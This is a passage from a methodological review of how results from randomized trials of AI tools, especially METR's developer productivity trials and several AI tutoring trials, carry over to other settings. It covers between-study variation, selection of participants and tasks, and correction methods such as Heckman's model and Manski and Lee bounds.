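The study has to record the same features as the target data, with the same definitions. The tutorial reports that a trial and a separate sample from the target often have few measured features in common. Unmeasured features are then a much bigger problem than the choice of statistical model. The easiest improvement would be for AI trials to publish results by task type and experience, and for companies to record a few of the same features before they need them.

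### Variation that remains after adjustment

Two trials of the same tool can have different true effects even after researchers adjust for everything they measured. Statisticians describe this with a random-effects model. In study j,

β_j = μ + u_j, where u_j has standard deviation τ

b_j = β_j + ε_j, where ε_j has standard deviation s_j.

Here μ is the average effect over many similar studies, β_j is the true effect in study j, and b_j is the effect measured in that study. The standard error s_j shrinks as a study grows, but the variation between studies, τ, does not. A huge trial in one company can therefore measure that company's effect precisely and still poorly predict the effect in another.

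Researchers can estimate τ from many studies by checking how much the results vary beyond what their standard errors would explain, but they can't separate the two sources of error with only one study. Readers who treat that study's result as "the" effect of the tool are assuming that τ is zero.

van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, propose borrowing τ from other research. They analysed 18,368 medical trials in 1,635 groups, each group covering one treatment. The median τ was 0.16 on a scale of standard deviations, a little over half the median size of the average effects. They then simulated a similar collection, in which they knew the true answers. The ordinary 95% interval from a single trial contained the average effect μ only 82% of the time, and 63% of the time when the trial's result was statistically significant. Intervals that used the borrowed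 information contained it 93% and 94% of the time.

### Borrowed variation and METR's coding trial

A 2026 reanalysis applied this method to the first coding trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR had found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The reanalysis took τ from 276 groups of medical trials and six groups of economic trials, which gave typical values of 0.22 and 0.31 respectively. Across five versions with different priors (assumptions about which values were plausible before seeing METR's data), the probability that the average effect μ is a slowdown was between 66% and 79%.

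According to its summary, repeat trials could show anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. This range is too narrow for repeat trials. It matches the 95% interval for the average effect μ in the one version, out of five, that took only τ from the economic trials, and a repeat trial would also deviate from that average. In the same version, the interval for the true effect in a new trial runs from 71% less time to 351% more. The narrowest interval in any version runs from 50% less to 142% more.

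A simpler calculation shows how much depends on τ. METR's result is 0.174 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.08. If we fix τ and assume nothing else about the average, we get:

| Assumed τ | Probability that the average effect is a slowdown | 95% range for the true effect in another trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2% to 39% more time |
| 0.10 | 91% | 13% less to 64% more |
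| 0.22 | 77% | 37% less to 123% more |
| 0.31 | 71% | 50% less to 185% more |

A slowdown is more likely than a speedup in every row, because a larger τ widens the range without moving its centre. But whether another trial could plausibly find that AI halves the time depends entirely on τ, and METR's trial provides no information about it.

The borrowed values are also questionable. Van Zwet and colleagues measure medical effects in standard deviations of the outcome, or on a related scale for yes-or-no results, while METR's effect is a change in the logarithm of time. The reanalysis doesn't describe any conversion between these scales. If the logarithms of task times had a standard deviation of 0.5, a τ of 0.22 standard deviations would become 0.11, and the results would be close to the table's second row. The economic value may have the same problem, and it is based on only 33 studies.

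Some of the variation in the medical trials comes from differences in patients that reweighting could remove, so the borrowed τ may be too large for a company that has already adjusted for its task mix. But the reanalysis suggests that effects may vary more for AI than for drugs, because AI helps with some tasks and replaces the person in others. In that case, τ could be too small.

The model also treats a future trial as another draw from the same collection. That is reasonable for the same tools in another company, but it is a poor assumption for tools released a year later, which would probably shift the average. The reanalysis's ranges are therefore not forecasts for newer tools, though it does show that one trial with 2025 tools could not determine their average effect.

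### Three AI tutors

Education has some direct evidence of how much effects vary between settings. Google's trial in Sierra Leone covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes built about two lessons a week around Gemini, with students working in pairs. Scores on an independently written test rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

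*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial mathematics sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same website would be expected to achieve without AI. In most of the schools, control classes used other practice software, so the alternative was stronger than ordinary teaching alone. Although 96% of students messaged the tutor at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days, so a district that recorded only who had tried the tutor would have badly overestimated its use.

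*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates at a large US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students' participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that the tutor displaced other study.

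If we use 0.07 for Tennessee, the three effects average about −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.32. That standard deviation is twice the typical medical τ, although part of it is sampling error and the trials used different tests. Both figures also depend on which trials we count. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.26 when instructors designed AI tools for problems in their own classes. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a gain of 0.23 among 334 students preparing for a test. Adding these two trials raises the average to 0.09 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.27. Their results also show that being at university can't by itself explain the loss that Liu and colleagues found.

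Some of this variation must have measurable causes, such as whether a teacher leads the sessions or what students would otherwise be doing. The economist Kasy and co-authors show how to predict an effect in a new setting by reweighting earlier studies' estimates, and some of their tools work with only three studies. But the three tutor trials differ in country, students' age, subject, tutor, alternative and outcome, so researchers can't tell from them which difference matters.

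An effect modifier measured in one study may not apply in another setting. In Sierra Leone, the gain was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. The Tennessee students started about 0.7 standard deviations below their local average, so applying the Sierra Leone pattern to them predicts a gain of roughly 0.12 standard deviations. This treats a weak student in Tennessee like a weak student in Port Loko District, although the two may know very different amounts of mathematics. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in gains by starting score, though their data could rule out only large differences.

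A school whose teachers are ready to plan and lead the sessions has some reason to give the Sierra Leone result more weight. However, none of the three trials randomized whether a teacher led the AI sessions, so reweighting their students cannot show the effect of having a teacher lead.

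## Which developers and tasks enter a trial

Reweighting can adjust only for the people and tasks in a study, and AI itself can affect who takes part and which tasks they submit. For its first trial with software developers, in early 2025, METR found participants who would work without AI on half of their tasks with little complaint. When it recruited for a second trial that August, more developers refused to take part, and many of those who joined withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

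### The first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, they had five years of experience with their project, which had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take much more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI but could still use a search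 engine.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% more time with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for the developers' forecasts:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε covers everything else. Being allowed to use AI changes the time by e^β − 1, an increase of 19%. In the screen recordings METR labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed and used it on 3 of the 54 where it wasn't.

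### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. That second estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points. Experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting an average cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR considers this gap a more robust finding than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but even its lower end is far from a 20% saving. METR also expects the gap to appear in more settings than the 19% slowdown.

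The developers overrated AI's help on nearly every task, but they were much better at ranking tasks and could roughly tell which ones suited AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times tasks actually took. The slowdown shrank steadily as the expected saving rose, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

The AI tool was optional, so developers who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. They may have kept using it because they were overconfident about how much it helped, or because it made the work more comfortable. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

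Later self-reports are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Nobody timed the respondents, and there is no good reason to think that the 2025 error still applies, so we can't correct their estimates by subtracting 40 points. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR tentatively guesses that they knew about the earlier gap and corrected for it, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

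### Limits on the slowdown result

The developers knew their code unusually well, and there is moderate evidence that this was part of why AI slowed them down. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they had done often and on tasks they could do from memory. AI might have helped a newcomer to the same project.

The projects were also hard for the AI. They were about ten years old on average, had strict standards, and depended on a lot of unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

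Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the trial tested models that are now very old. It also can't show how much practice with Cursor would have helped. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to save about 25% of their time, but after publication a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer's tasks brings the estimated time saving for experienced users to roughly zero.

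METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since used other methods to study AI's effect on a company that develops AI models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the assessment's main estimate is roughly twice the earlier pace of model improvement, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. That pace is a different quantity from time per task, so the estimate doesn't update the 19%.

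### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that METR began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour but again randomized each task.

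| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 16% less |
| Second, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 22% more |
| Second, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4% more |

A minus sign in the middle columns means that tasks took less time. The last column restates the same estimates as speed. Someone whose tasks take 0.82 times as long can do 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as much in an hour. METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, probably makes this mistake. It describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, although the estimate had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

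Both new intervals include zero. If we treat the two trials as independent, the returning developers' result differs from the original 19% by about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. But the 19% is an average over all 16 developers, and the ten who came back may have had a different result the first time. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Its main concern is which developers and tasks entered the experiment.

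### Selection before the coin toss

A growing share of developers told METR they would not do half of their work without AI, even for pay. One participant in the first trial hesitated to join the second, explaining, "I really like using AI!" The second trial's lower pay probably kept people away as well, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more.

The comparison inside the experiment is still fair, because the developers who refuse are missing from both arms. But their refusals limit who the result applies to, as in the earlier example of clinicians who volunteer for a trial. The bias probably runs in the opposite direction from that example. The developers who refuse are likely to be the ones AI helps most, so the trial would understate the average saving.

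Developers who joined could still withhold tasks, and between 30% and 50% told METR that they had left some out because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. If 40% of developers each withheld one task in ten, the experiment would lose only 4% of its tasks. Withholding tasks, too, leaves the comparison fair for the tasks submitted, but it probably makes AI look less useful than it is across all the developers' work. The first trial gives some evidence of a bias in that direction, since AI did better there on the tasks where developers expected more from it.

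METR argues that the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That holds if the missing tasks are about as long as the others, but one developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If a month's work consisted of one such task and ten 2-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, it would take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer withheld the long task, the trial would show no saving. Even with that task included, the estimate from METR's regression would be only about 19%, because the regression uses the logarithm of time and weights every task equally.

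Randomization can't repair any of this, because the coin toss comes after developers have decided what to submit. With Y(1) and Y(0) as the logarithm of a task's time with and without AI, the trial estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | submitted]

and the effect on all of the developers' work is E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The two differ whenever AI's effect on withheld tasks differs from its effect on submitted ones. A larger sample doesn't close this gap. The second experiment had over three times as many tasks as the first, and its result is harder to interpret. Statistical corrections would need some information about the tasks that developers held back.

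### Problems after the coin toss

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to the no-AI arm, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. In principle, this is more serious than developers refusing to join, because it can make the arms differ in more than AI use and bias the comparison between them.

When developers abandon tasks, the direction of the bias depends on which tasks they abandon. In a hypothetical trial, each arm has three tasks that take one hour by hand and three that take three hours, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. AI cuts the time for every task by a quarter, so the averages should be 2 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it. But if developers in the arm without AI give up on two of the long tasks, the four they finish also average 1.5 hours, so AI seems to make no difference. If they gave up on short tasks instead, perhaps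 because typing routine code by hand is dull, AI would look better than it was. Adjusting for forecast task times helps when developers drop tasks they expected to be long, but not when they drop tasks that turned out harder than expected.

This was a small problem in the first trial. Developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. Becker and colleagues checked these by hand and found no sign that developers dropped them because of whether they had been assigned to use AI. But they couldn't rule out an effect of task order. Developers chose when to do each task after learning whether they could use AI, and if they saved their most alert hours for tasks without it, they would look slower with AI than they really were.

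Recording time has also become harder. In the second experiment, some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while it ran. If a developer does this for an hour and logs an hour for each task, the record shows two hours for one hour of work, which hides some of AI's benefit. But logging only the time spent writing instructions may leave out the time spent checking on the agent, which makes AI look faster than it is. If the other task is done without AI, interruptions from the agent lengthen it and exaggerate the time saved. These errors affect the comparison inside the trial, and their net direction is unclear.

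METR judged the problems with unfinished tasks and time records to be less severe than the missing people and tasks, but the difficulty of timing work done with parallel agents may matter more as such work becomes common. In an exploratory analysis of seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with Claude Code, a coding agent. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound and suggests that running more agents at once may raise them. Developers may therefore save the most time when they run several agents at once, which is also when their time is hardest to measure.

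### Why the bias grows as AI improves

Developers who join this kind of trial risk having to do any task they submit without AI. As AI improves, they lose more by working without it, and they lose the most on tasks where AI helps most.

Withholding tasks could hide a large benefit entirely. In an invented example, every task takes 5 hours by hand, AI helps with half of them, and developers withhold any task on which working without AI would add more than 2 hours. An early model saves 1 hour on each task it helps with, so developers submit everything, and the trial correctly finds an average saving of 10%. A later model saves 4 hours on each of the same tasks. Developers now withhold every task AI helps with, and the trial finds no saving, although the true average has risen to 40%.

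Real developers won't follow such a strict rule, and higher pay would persuade some of them to submit more tasks. But METR notes in its survey report that such trials may become more expensive, because doing tasks without AI takes more and more extra effort. That growing effort also makes a series of these trials a poor way to track progress, because each new result would reflect both a better tool and a more selected set of tasks.

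### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. The people who did not take part expected the most from AI, and participants left out the tasks on which they expected it to help most. If those expectations were even roughly right, AI saves more time than the trial measured.

This argument concerns only bias, so it doesn't make the table's estimates lower bounds on the time saved. The intervals for both groups extend to a 9% increase in time. Even if every missing task would have favoured AI, chance alone could have made a small slowdown on the submitted tasks look like a saving.

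It also assumes that people who want AI gain time from it. In the first trial, most developers kept using a tool that had slowed them down on average. One participant in the second compared doing too much without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could be a complaint about effort as easily as about time. The first trial's evidence that developers can rank tasks supports METR's case about the withheld tasks. It is weaker support for the case about absent developers, because 16 people are too few to show whether optimists gain more than sceptics.

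Some selection may work in the other direction. Developers had to describe each task in advance, which favours work with a clear scope, and the first trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. If AI helps less with the work left out, its effect on a developer's whole week would be smaller than in the trial. Becker and colleagues were unsure about this, since experts are also fastest on small, well-defined tasks.

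The developers' own skills could also have changed. Becker and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. If that had happened by late 2025, part of the returning developers' 18% would reflect slower work without AI. The figure would still be right about the effect of taking the tools away now, but it would exaggerate how much faster AI had made those developers than they used to be. Resentment could also inflate the figure, since developers knew which tasks they had to do without AI and may have put less effort into them.

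METR is probably right about the direction of the bias for its own participants, because they said which tasks they were holding back and why. The size of the bias is much less certain, because nobody timed those tasks. A company whose staff already do most of their work through agents should put the least weight on these estimates, since developers who work that way were probably the most likely to stay out of the experiment.

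## Correcting for selection and designing around it

Several statistical methods can estimate or limit the bias from missing developers and tasks, but all of them require information or assumptions about what is missing. Without either, researchers need a different kind of trial.

### Selection that weighting can repair

Inverse-odds weighting works when people or tasks are missing for reasons that appear in the data, such as the size of a developer's project. It fails when developers hold back tasks because they expect AI to help with them, and nobody records that expectation.

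If METR's developers made their forecasts for every task on their list before choosing which to submit, expected benefit would be recorded like any other task feature.

In a hypothetical example, a developer lists 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. The developer expects AI to save a little time on 60 of them and a lot on the other 40, and submits all of the 60 but only 10 of the 40. AI saves 5% of the time on the 60 and 40% on the 10, so the average for the 70 submitted tasks is 10%. Counting each of the 10 tasks four times, to represent all 40, raises the estimate to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%.

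That is right if the 30 withheld tasks resemble the 10 submitted ones. But the developer may have withheld the tasks where AI helps most, for reasons the forecast was too crude to capture. If AI would have saved 60% on those 30, the true average is 25%, and weighting has recovered 9 of the 15 missing percentage points. If the developer had submitted none of the 40, there would have been no results from them to weight.

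### Heckman's correction

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for dealing with selection that depends on something nobody recorded. A standard example is women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women with jobs. If women who could earn more are also more likely to work, the average wage in the data is higher than the average wage all women could earn.

The method uses one equation for entry into the data and one for the outcome. In a trial that assigns AI by coin toss, a developer submits a task if

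a + b × pay + v > 0

and the saving from AI on that task is

D = m + e.

Here m is the average saving over all tasks, which we want to estimate, and e is one task's saving minus m. The term v covers everything except pay that affects a developer's willingness to submit the task. If v and e are unrelated, the submitted tasks are representative. If their correlation ρ is negative, developers are least willing to submit the tasks on which AI saves most.

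Heckman's model assumes that v and e follow bell curves. If v has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of σ, the average saving on submitted tasks is

E[D | submitted] = m + ρσλ.

The correction term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the share of tasks that developers submit. It is zero if they submit everything, about 0.2 if they submit 90%, and about 0.8 if they submit half.

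A single trial gives one equation with two unknowns, m and ρσ. To solve it, researchers need something that changes participation but not the saving from AI. Suppose they offer a random half of developers $50 an hour and the rest $150. In this invented case, developers submit 50% of their tasks at the lower rate, and AI saves 6% on them. At the higher rate they submit 90%, and AI saves 18%. Then

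6 = m + 0.8ρσ

18 = m + 0.2ρσ

which gives ρσ = −20 and m = 22. The estimated saving over all tasks is 22%, more than the trial found at either rate.

The 22% overall saving comes partly from the data and partly from the bell curves. If every task submitted at $50 would also be submitted at $150, the higher rate brought in another 40% of tasks, and AI must save (0.9 × 18 − 0.5 × 6)/0.4 = 33% on them, whether or not the bell curves are right. An overall saving of 22% also requires AI to save nearly 60% on the remaining tenth of tasks. Nobody submitted those at either rate, so that figure depends on the bell curves. If AI saved 33% on those tasks too, the overall saving would be 19.5%.

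*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) makes the same distinction for surveys. Randomly varied requests can reveal the average answer of the people they bring in, but estimating the average for the whole population requires extrapolation, such as with Heckman's model. Without anything like randomized pay, the model can still produce an estimate, but that estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curves.

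### Could randomized pay serve?

Survey researchers already use random incentives for this purpose. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) varied the incentives and reminders in emails to academics. The response rate was 1.9% with no incentive or reminder and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a survey that offered a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would get a donation, both, or neither. Of the 131,672 people emailed, 3.33% completed it. When more than 95% of people don't take part whatever the offer, the correction relies heavily on the model. A coding trial could do much better if pay persuaded developers to submit most of their tasks.

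Pay must also leave the effect of AI unchanged, which is less certain. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) mentions a theory that payment encourages people both to take part and to give more accurate and complete answers. A well-paid developer might similarly try harder on tasks without AI, which would shrink the measured saving. Researchers could avoid this by offering different rates at random and then paying everyone the highest rate once they have submitted their tasks, though the surprise would probably work only once.

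They would also need to know how many tasks developers held back at each rate, since λ depends on that number. This is another reason to ask for the full list of tasks first.

METR's own pay cut can't be used for this. METR offered everyone in a given trial the same rate, and the AI tools, most of the developers and many of the projects also changed between the trials. Even the ten developers who took part in both had better tools when their pay was lower. Any of these changes could have affected both which tasks developers submitted and how much time AI saved on them.

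### Bounds for missing and unfinished tasks

The economist Charles Manski took a more cautious approach, which is to work out every answer that the missing data would allow. Suppose AI saves 6% on the 70% of tasks that developers submit, and would save somewhere between 0% and 80% on the missing 30%. These numbers are invented, and all tasks would take equally long by hand. The overall saving is then at least

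0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2%

and at most

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 80 = 28.2%.

The range from 0% to 80% is an assumption. Manski's worst-case bounds allow anything logically possible. AI can't save more than 100% of the time, which would put the upper limit at 34.2%, but it could add any amount of time, so there would be no lower limit. METR's first trial gives some support for the assumed lower limit of 0%, because AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks they expected it to help most.

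Persuading developers to submit more of their tasks would narrow the 4.2% to 28.2% range, whereas a larger trial would not. If only 10% of tasks were missing and the other assumptions stayed the same, the range would be 5.4% to 13.4%. The range also depends on how long the missing tasks are. If each would take three times as long without AI as a submitted one, the missing 30% of tasks would make up 56% of the hours, and the overall saving could be from 2.6% to 47.6%.

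Lee's bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, apply when developers finish the tasks in a trial more often in one arm than in the other. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that they cover only cases whose outcome researchers would observe with or without the treatment, which here means tasks a developer would finish with or without AI. The main assumption, monotonicity, is that a developer who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI.

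Suppose a trial has ten tasks in each arm. Developers finish eight without AI, in an average of 3 hours. With AI they finish nine, which take 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 hours. These also average 3 hours, so AI seems to make no difference to speed. But under monotonicity, about one of the nine was finished only because of AI, and nobody knows which. Dropping the 9-hour task leaves an average of 2.25 hours, a saving of 25%. Dropping a 1-hour task leaves 3.25 hours, a slowdown of 8%. For tasks that developers would finish either way, the effect lies between those two figures, before allowing for chance.

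Lee also showed that using recorded features can tighten the bounds. In a coding trial, researchers could trim separately for tasks with short and long forecasts. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that monotonicity is sometimes doubtful and that the bounds are often wide even when it holds. Monotonicity could easily fail in a coding trial, since some developers may abandon a task because they have to type everything by hand, and others because an agent has made a mess of the code. Okamoto replaces monotonicity with a weaker, probabilistic version and narrows the bounds by making an assumption about the shape of the outcome distribution. These methods don't help with tasks that developers never submitted.

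### How much would AI have to save on the missing tasks?

Worst-case bounds treat every possibility alike, although some are much more believable than others. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers instead vary the assumptions about the missing cases and show how the conclusion changes. If AI saves 6% on submitted tasks, and all tasks would take equally long by hand, the overall saving is:

| Saving on missing tasks | 10% of tasks missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
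|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 10.2% | 13% |
| 40% | 9.4% | 16.2% | 23% |
| 80% | 13.4% | 28.2% | 43% |

One can also work backwards from a claim. If 30% of tasks are missing, AI would have to save about 53% of the time on them to save 20% overall. If half are missing, it would have to save 94% on them to save 50% overall. So if selection is hiding a doubling of speed, either AI saves that much on the missing tasks or those tasks are much longer than the others.

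The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried a rough version of this on METR's second data set. Over the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This cutoff favours long tasks, because only tasks expected to take more than an hour without AI can meet it, and TFD chose it partly because it made the difference larger. In a separate model that let the effect vary by developer, the average saving was 7% and the largest for any developer was 25%.

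To allow for selection, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would help them about as much as it helped the top of the observed range. The calculation averages four numbers: the 6% for the whole sample, the 25% for the developer with the largest saving, and each of these plus the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task. These rounded figures average 19%, while TFD reports 20%, presumably because it used unrounded ones.

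TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and says its 20% figure is not a best guess. The figure amounts to assuming that half of the work is missing and that AI would save 34% on it. The missing share may be much smaller. If it were a fifth, with the same 34% saving, the overall saving would be about 12%. The 20% figure isn't an upper limit either, because one of METR's developers avoided tasks on which they expected AI to save 90% of the time, far more than any saving in TFD's calculation. The reanalysis shows that selection could plausibly have hidden a saving of 20%, but the data on submitted tasks can't show whether it did.

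### Trials that keep a group without AI

METR has suggested shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. Some developers who would refuse to give up AI for months might do so for two days, and good pay should make them less inclined to withhold tedious tasks. But a two-day trial can't include a two-week task, and it leaves little time to learn a new tool. Paying more also changes who takes part, because a reward skews a sample towards people who think it is worth the trouble of participating (*Take it or Leave it*, 2012). A developer who earns far more than $150 an hour may still stay away.

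Researchers could instead randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, since tasks would no longer be randomized individually. METR expects this to worsen selection among developers, because anyone who joins risks working without AI for the whole trial. Developers assigned to work without AI may also drop out more often, in which case researchers would need Lee's bounds again.

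This design is also less precise, because one developer's tasks tend to resemble each other. If 57 developers each did 14 tasks, and the times for each developer's tasks had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), the 798 tasks would give only as much information as 798/(1 + 13 × 0.3) ≈ 163 independent ones.

One advantage of randomizing people is that nobody has to switch between working with and without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with AI, people who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If programmers react similarly, a trial that alternates between the two conditions will make work without AI look slower than it would otherwise be. Randomizing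 people doesn't remove the effects of existing habits, however. A developer who has used AI every day for two years will still have to adjust if assigned to work without it.

When researchers assign every participant the same fixed tasks, developers can't withhold any of their work, though they can still refuse to take part. But the researchers' choice of tasks introduces a new selection problem. Researchers need tasks that a stranger can start immediately and that somebody can grade, which rules out much of what makes real projects hard. In particular, giving every developer the same unfamiliar program can't show how AI affects their work on code they have maintained for years.

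Medical researchers sometimes run preference trials to include patients who refuse random assignment. Patients with a strong preference get the treatment they want, and the rest are assigned at random. A coding trial with this design would include developers who won't work without AI. Researchers could record who these developers are, what they work on and how long it takes them with AI, but would still not know how long the same work takes them without it.

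A version with two coin tosses can partly fill this gap. The first decides whether developers may choose to use AI, and the second assigns AI or no AI to those who may not choose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the developers who may choose pick AI, and the other 20% work without it and average 90 minutes a task. Developers assigned to work without AI average 98 minutes. Since the groups are alike, 20% of these developers would have chosen to work without AI and also average 90 minutes, so the other 80% must average (98 − 0.2 × 90)/0.8 = 100 minutes. If the developers who chose AI average 60 minutes, AI reduces time per task by 40% for developers who want to use it.

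This calculation assumes that having a choice doesn't itself change how fast people work. It also requires everyone to accept that they might have to work without AI, so it leaves out the people who most want to avoid that. The simpler design could include them.

### Phased rollouts

In a phased rollout, a company gives a new tool to all its staff but decides at random who gets it first. People are much more likely to accept a delay than to give up something they already use. If the company tracks all their work, staff also can't withhold tasks from the study. This is probably the best of these designs for a company that wants to know what a tool does for its own staff, because the study takes place in the target setting.

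The comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, so it covers only the early months of use. Colleagues may also share what they learn, or the tool itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to how people affect each other, which here would usually mean randomizing whole teams.

The waiting group also may not represent people without AI. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, points out that people without the trial's tool may be quietly adopting other AI, in which case the trial compares one AI with another. The tool may also change during the trial. Across 741 AI-related research efforts in an economics trial registry, the average planned length was 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of models. A year-long rollout could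 therefore give its last group a very different product from its first.

CGD also recommends adding an arm that tests a version that would be feasible at scale, even if a better one exists. This arm might use a cheaper model, or be supervised by the sort of official who would run the programme in practice. It brings the treatment closer to deployment, though it doesn't reduce selection. A company could do the same by giving one group the tool with the short training video that everyone will eventually get, and another group the tool with an expert on hand.

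### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and randomize whether they get an older or a newer model. People who rely heavily on AI then have much less reason to refuse to take part. If researchers also fix the task, participants can't withhold the work on which the newer model would help most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speedup.

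The pilot used only one task, so adding participants can't show how much the ratio varies between tasks. The ratio also depends on what result researchers require people to reach. Suppose people using an older model spend eight hours cutting a script's running time from 100 minutes to 50. People using a newer model get it down to 50 minutes in 4.4 hours, and to 45 minutes by the end of eight hours. It would be true both that the newer model made people 1.8 times as fast and that it gave them a script that takes 10% less time to run, but a manager might pay much more for the model after hearing the first description.

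Making code run faster also suits this design unusually well, because anyone can measure the result and participants can keep improving it for eight hours, but much software work can't be scored this way. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports an observational study of developers who temporarily lost Fable 5, in which going back to an older model made no clear difference to how much of their work was merged.

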